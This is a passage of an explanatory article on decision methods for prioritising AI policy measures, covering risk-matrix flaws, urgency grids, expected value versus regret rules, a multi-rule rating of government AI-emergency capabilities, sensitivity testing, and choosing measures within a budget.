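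In AI policy, too, mild measures are usually the easiest to adopt and the most ambitious ones the least likely to be adopted. The appliedAI Institute's map is less exposed to the problem, because it rates several measures as having extreme impact and a probability of 1, and it includes no very unlikely measures. A planner who added an international treaty with a 3% chance of adoption would need to be more careful.

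Risk matrices used in practice have often been worse than Cox's theory requires. In a review described by the Journal of Petroleum Technology, most of the papers had matrices with inconsistent colours, where some red cells were less risky than yellow ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems, including arithmetic on ratings that only express an order, and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods.

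### What defenders of grids reply

People who defend grids mostly value them for prompting discussion and giving a quick overview, rather than for the ranking. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that grids keep a workshop on track. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them for giving senior managers a quick overview of the main issues without too much detail. In another article, Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings but objects that the critics study poorly defined grids in isolation from the information people use with them. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which does not show how people use the drug.

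Others say they have no numbers to use instead. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble with Risk Matrices*, replies that verbal ratings have all the usual weaknesses of subjective judgement. Changing a guess from "perhaps 5 to 30%" to "low" doesn't make it more reliable, and a planner can at least do calculations with the range.

Grids are also harder to read than they look. For *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. In the first, people saw invented flood risks in one of three kinds of grid or in a short paragraph of text. The grids used the British risk register's likelihood bands, each of which covers probabilities about five times as high as the one below. Participants then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks. According to the Winton Centre, where the researchers worked, people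 with the usual kind of grid got only seven right.

The grids were not always better than text. People understood the grid better when its bands were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, because the labels then showed how much each step mattered. An impact scale from "medium" to "extreme" also needs labels that show this. The Winton Centre also found that cell colours biased decisions. People preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to have this preference. A planner might likewise favour a campaign that raised a measure's probability from 24% to 26%, across a cell boundary, over one that raised it from 30% to 40% within a cell.

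Some researchers have tried to fix the flaws in grids. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, propose a framework for weather warnings that keeps the matrix but lets forecasters check its performance afterwards. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* reviews ways to show uncertainty. On a map of AI measures, an annual audit law with a 26 to 72% chance of adoption could appear as a long bar instead of a dot.

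The grid is useful for discussion and display, as its defenders say, but Cox is right to criticise it as a way to rank measures. Planners can calculate each measure's value first, then draw the grid with those values marked on it. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes professional information and software, recommends spending less time deciding whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time mapping how accidents could happen. Planners can then rank the safeguards that would prevent those accidents.

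### Urgency as an axis

A grid can use urgency instead of probability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) sorts AI dangers by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on the harm's possible reach, duration and reversibility.

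| | Local, easily corrected consequences | Wide or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | Routine management | Long-term monitoring and gradual adjustment |
| More urgent | Rapid response to contain the harm | Safeguards before release, and readiness to intervene |

This arrangement gives officials a type of response for each danger and avoids an argument over the probability of catastrophe, which the report considers uncertain. But like a risk register, it sorts dangers rather than measures. The World Internet Conference's grid has no numerical thresholds, and without probabilities it can't show how much any safeguard is worth.

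Urgency is more useful for deciding which measure to start first. Suppose a team can set up only one measure a year. Measure A is worth 10 units if started now and 6 if started next year. Measure B is worth 15 now and 14 next year. Starting with A yields 24 units (10 + 14), and starting with B yields 21 (15 + 6). B is worth more, but A should come first because it loses more value if delayed. A planner can replace an urgency rating such as "immediate" with an estimate of how much value the measure would lose if delayed a year.

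### Expected value or largest regret

Using numbers removes the ambiguity of words, but a government still has to decide how cautious to be. The next table compares the two invented measures from the no-regret test, using the appliedAI Institute's weights for the three scenarios. Suppose the government can fund only one of the measures.

| Measure | Plateau (5%) | Continued pace (50%) | Accelerated (45%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
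|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | +1 | +3 | +6 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Public computing build-out | −4 | +3 | +10 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The build-out has the higher expected value because its extra 4 units in the accelerated scenario far outweigh its losses in a plateau. Reporting ranks first under the regret rule, which selects the measure with the smallest maximum regret.

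The two measures do equally well at the continued pace, so that scenario's weight doesn't affect their order. The build-out has the higher expected value if 4 × P(accelerated) is greater than 5 × P(plateau), so an acceleration must be more than 1.25 times as probable as a plateau. The institute considers it nine times as probable, which puts the build-out first. The build-out would stay first even if the chance of an acceleration were cut to a quarter and the difference were added to the continued-pace scenario. But weighting the British scenarios equally gives 40% to a plateau, 40% to the continued pace and 20% to an acceleration, and reporting then has the higher expected value, at 2.8 against 1.6.

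The regret rule's main advantage when experts can't agree on weights is that it doesn't need them. But without weights, the rule would select reporting here even if the chance of a plateau were one in a million. That is hard to defend when the difference in regret is a single unit. The rule makes more sense when one of the losses would be too large for the government to recover from.

Oddly, adding a bad option can also change the regret rule's choice between two better ones. Suppose somebody proposes a crash programme of computer building that would lose 10 units in a plateau, break even at the continued pace and gain 12 in an acceleration. Its largest regret is 11, so it ranks below both reporting and the build-out. But it raises the best result in an acceleration from 10 to 12, which raises reporting's largest regret from 4 to 6. The build-out's stays at 5, so the build-out now ranks above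 reporting. The expected values of the two measures don't depend on what else is on the list. Anyone who ranks measures by regret should therefore publish the full list of alternatives and check whether removing the weakest ones changes the winner.

### Five decision rules on one set of ratings

Mengesha and colleagues rate government capabilities for AI emergencies once, then apply several decision rules to the same ratings. They use neither scenario weights nor arithmetic on verbal ratings. Each capability combines a function with a target. For example, "contain" combined with "deployment" is the ability to cut off an AI system already in use.

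The paper's scenarios cover loss of control over AI, the concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. It rates each scenario's severity as 1 for national or systemic harm, 2 for a global catastrophe, and 3 for a threat to humanity's existence. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

To rate a capability in a scenario, the rater divides the story into a sequence of moments. The rater looks for the earliest moment at which the capability is needed, a government acting in good faith would know this and agree to use it, and it could reach its target. Three yes-or-no questions, or "gates", follow:

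- Applicable (A): does the capability meet a need that the scenario creates?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation?

The rater also scores effectiveness (E) from 1 (negligible) to 3 (enough to change the course of the crisis), and externalities (X), the side effects of using the capability, from 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (severe harm). Harm is severe if it lasts for years after the government stops using the capability, or if it falls on people who faced little of the original danger. With separate scales, a planner can see when a capability is both highly effective and highly damaging, which a single score would hide.

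The five rules use these ratings and the severity of the scenario (S).

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects | A and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2 |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects | E = 3 and X ≤ 2 |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort | E ≥ 2 and X = 1 |
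| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute | N and E ≥ 2 |
| Worst-case | The same, but only in existential scenarios | N and E ≥ 2 and S = 3 |

A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets that rule's condition. A capability that meets the no-regret condition in 14 of 28 scenarios scores 0.5. The paper is inconsistent about the last rule, because an earlier footnote also includes global catastrophes (S ≥ 2).

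Most rules gave nearly the same order for the 13 capabilities the team rated. Mobilising institutions and organising joint action with other countries came at or near the top under almost every rule. If this result held in a larger study, a government could start on those capabilities before deciding how cautious it wanted to be.

The decisive-only rule was the exception. Under it, containing AI systems in use scored highest, at 0.32 (nine of the 28 scenarios), while mobilising institutions scored only 0.04 (one scenario). Containment helps in fewer crises than coordination does, but it can stop a crisis completely, which coordination seldom does.

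Some agreement among the other four rules is to be expected, because they all count a capability as soon as it is partly effective. The remaining rule, which has a stricter test of effectiveness, is the only one that changed the order. The rules also overlap, since any capability that passes the do-no-harm test in a scenario also passes the no-regret test. A harder test of agreement would include rules that differ more, such as one that subtracts costs or one that counts only capabilities a government can't improvise. None of the five rules uses the deployable gate, although the team rated it.

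The no-regret rule is also weaker than its name suggests. Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret capability as one that is useful in any future and never backfires, but their condition allows significant side effects as long as they are not severe. The score measures how often a capability meets the condition, so even the highest-scoring capabilities in the no-regret column may fail it in many scenarios. The team also checked its crises against the Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030 and found that each crisis could occur in at least two. It calls the resulting demand for capabilities no-regret, even though two scenarios is a much lower standard than all five.

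Worst-case scores are low because only seven of the 28 scenarios are existential, so no capability can score above 0.25 if the score is a share of all 28. The planner should compare capabilities within that column and not read a low score as a sign that preparation is useless. When the team looked for capabilities that only existential scenarios required, it found a single group of four, for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government that wanted to prepare for the very worst outcomes would have a short list to consider, although some of the other 52 capabilities might also belong on it.

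Mengesha and colleagues hold the specific ranking "lightly". A full study would need ratings for 65 × 28, or 1,820, combinations, with several raters for each. They tried using language models as raters, but want researchers to check the models against experts first. They accept that their ratings reflect their own assumptions, especially about things no state has done. The ratings assume a generally competent government, so a real government would have to audit what it can already do. The team describes the result as an ordering, so a finance ministry could not use it to work out how to divide a budget.

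### Varying the inputs

A planner can test a first ranking by changing one input at a time until the order changes. The build-out's expected value is 1.55 units higher than that of reporting. The build-out's result in a plateau would have to fall from −4 to −35 to close this gap, because a plateau has only a 5% weight. Its result in an acceleration would have to fall only from +10 to about +6.6. More research on the benefits of computing capacity in an acceleration is therefore much more useful than a better estimate of the losses in a plateau.

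A planner who used the regret rule would instead need a better estimate of how much the build-out loses in a plateau. If it lost 3 units rather than 4, its largest regret would equal that of reporting.

A measure's chance of adoption can matter more than either. The figures in the table assume that the government adopts the measure it chooses, which is reasonable for a minister who can adopt it directly. An outside institute has to multiply each figure by the chance that the government takes its advice. If, in every scenario, reporting has a 60% chance of adoption and the build-out has a 30% chance, their values fall to 2.55 and 1.74, and reporting leads. The build-out stays ahead only if its chance of adoption is at least 73% of reporting's.

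Changing one input at a time can miss combinations of errors. A computer can draw all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, calculate the ranking, and repeat this thousands of times. Suppose the errors in the six results for the two measures are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units. The build-out then has the higher expected value in about 79% of runs. If better evidence halves that standard deviation, the share rises to about 95%. Each run should use the same scenario weights for all the measures, since they all face the same future, whether it brings a plateau or an acceleration.

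If the list is long, the planner can record how often each measure ranks in the top five. A measure that ranks there in nine runs out of ten is a safe choice, even if it seldom comes first. One that comes first in 30% of runs and falls into the bottom half in the rest deserves a pilot or more research before the government commits much money to it. The planner should also repeat the test with different decision rules and values for words such as "extreme". Before doing any of this, the planner should adjust noisy estimates for the optimizer's curse.

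### Choosing a set within a budget

The best set of measures a government can afford may not include the highest-ranked one. The next table adds three invented measures to the comparison and lists the cost of each. The benefits are expected values, net of costs, assuming the measures are adopted.

| Measure | Cost | Expected net benefit | Net benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing build-out | 10 | 5.8 | 0.58 |
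| Incident reporting | 2 | 4.25 | 2.13 |
| Model-testing centre | 4 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Offline backups for hospitals | 5 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Emergency response team | 3 | 2.4 | 0.80 |

With a budget of 10 units, the government could buy the build-out and gain 5.8. It could instead buy reporting, the testing centre and the response team for 9 units and gain 10.15, so the measure with the highest expected value is not in the best set.

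Working down the last column is a good start, but it can miss the best set of measures near the limit of the budget. With 11 units, the same three measures would leave 2 units unspent. Replacing the response team with the hospital backups uses the whole budget and raises the total to 10.75, even though the backups return less per unit of cost. Twenty measures have about a million possible combinations, which a computer can check in seconds. If trained staff are scarcer than money, the computer can also reject any set that needs too many people.

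A set of measures can also pass a test that some of its members fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that helping small firms adopt existing AI might gain 5 units in a plateau, 3 at the continued pace and 1 in an acceleration. Adding these to the figures for the build-out gives +1, +6 and +11. The pair therefore beats doing nothing in every scenario, although the build-out alone loses 4 units in a plateau. A cautious government may prefer this pair to a set with a higher average and a possible loss. But adding the second measure doesn't improve the build-out, and the government should still check whether it could do more good with the build-out money.

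An institute also needs to spread the risk that its proposals won't be adopted. If three measures each have a 50% chance of adoption and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in eight. If all three depend on the same coalition staying in office, that chance could be as high as one in two. The institute could reduce this risk by putting one proposal to the national government, another to a regional government and a third to companies.

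### When measures depend on one another

Adding up benefits works only if each measure's value doesn't depend on what else the government does. The ratings by Mengesha and colleagues suggest that it often does in an AI emergency. In some of their loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary, so a gap in any one would make the response fail. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 28% chance of having all of them ready. Far fewer capabilities were necessary in the biological scenarios, and none were necessary in one scenario about a race to build AGI.

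This creates a problem for any method that rates capabilities separately. Suppose a government lacks two of the 12, and the response works only if it buys both. A rater who assumes the other is still missing will value each purchase at zero, and a rater who assumes it is in place will credit each with the whole benefit. Mengesha and colleagues tell raters to assume that capabilities needed before the one being rated are missing and that those needed after it are present. This makes the ratings consistent, but a planner can't add them up to find the value of a package. The two purchases should appear on the list as one measure, with their combined cost.

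For most lists, checking the few pairs with an obvious connection is enough. In the budget example, the testing centre might depend on incident reports to choose its tests. Suppose its net benefit is 3.5 units if the reporting law passes and 1 if it fails. If the law fails, the testing centre and the response team together produce 3.4 units, and the best use of the 10-unit budget is the computing build-out, which produces 5.8.

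The government must then decide whether to wait for the vote. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, funding the testing centre and the response team now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10.15 + 0.5 × 3.4, or about 6.8 units. Waiting and choosing the best set after the vote gives 0.5 × 10.15 + 0.5 × 5.8, or about 8.0. The government should therefore wait if the delay reduces this value by less than 1.2 units.
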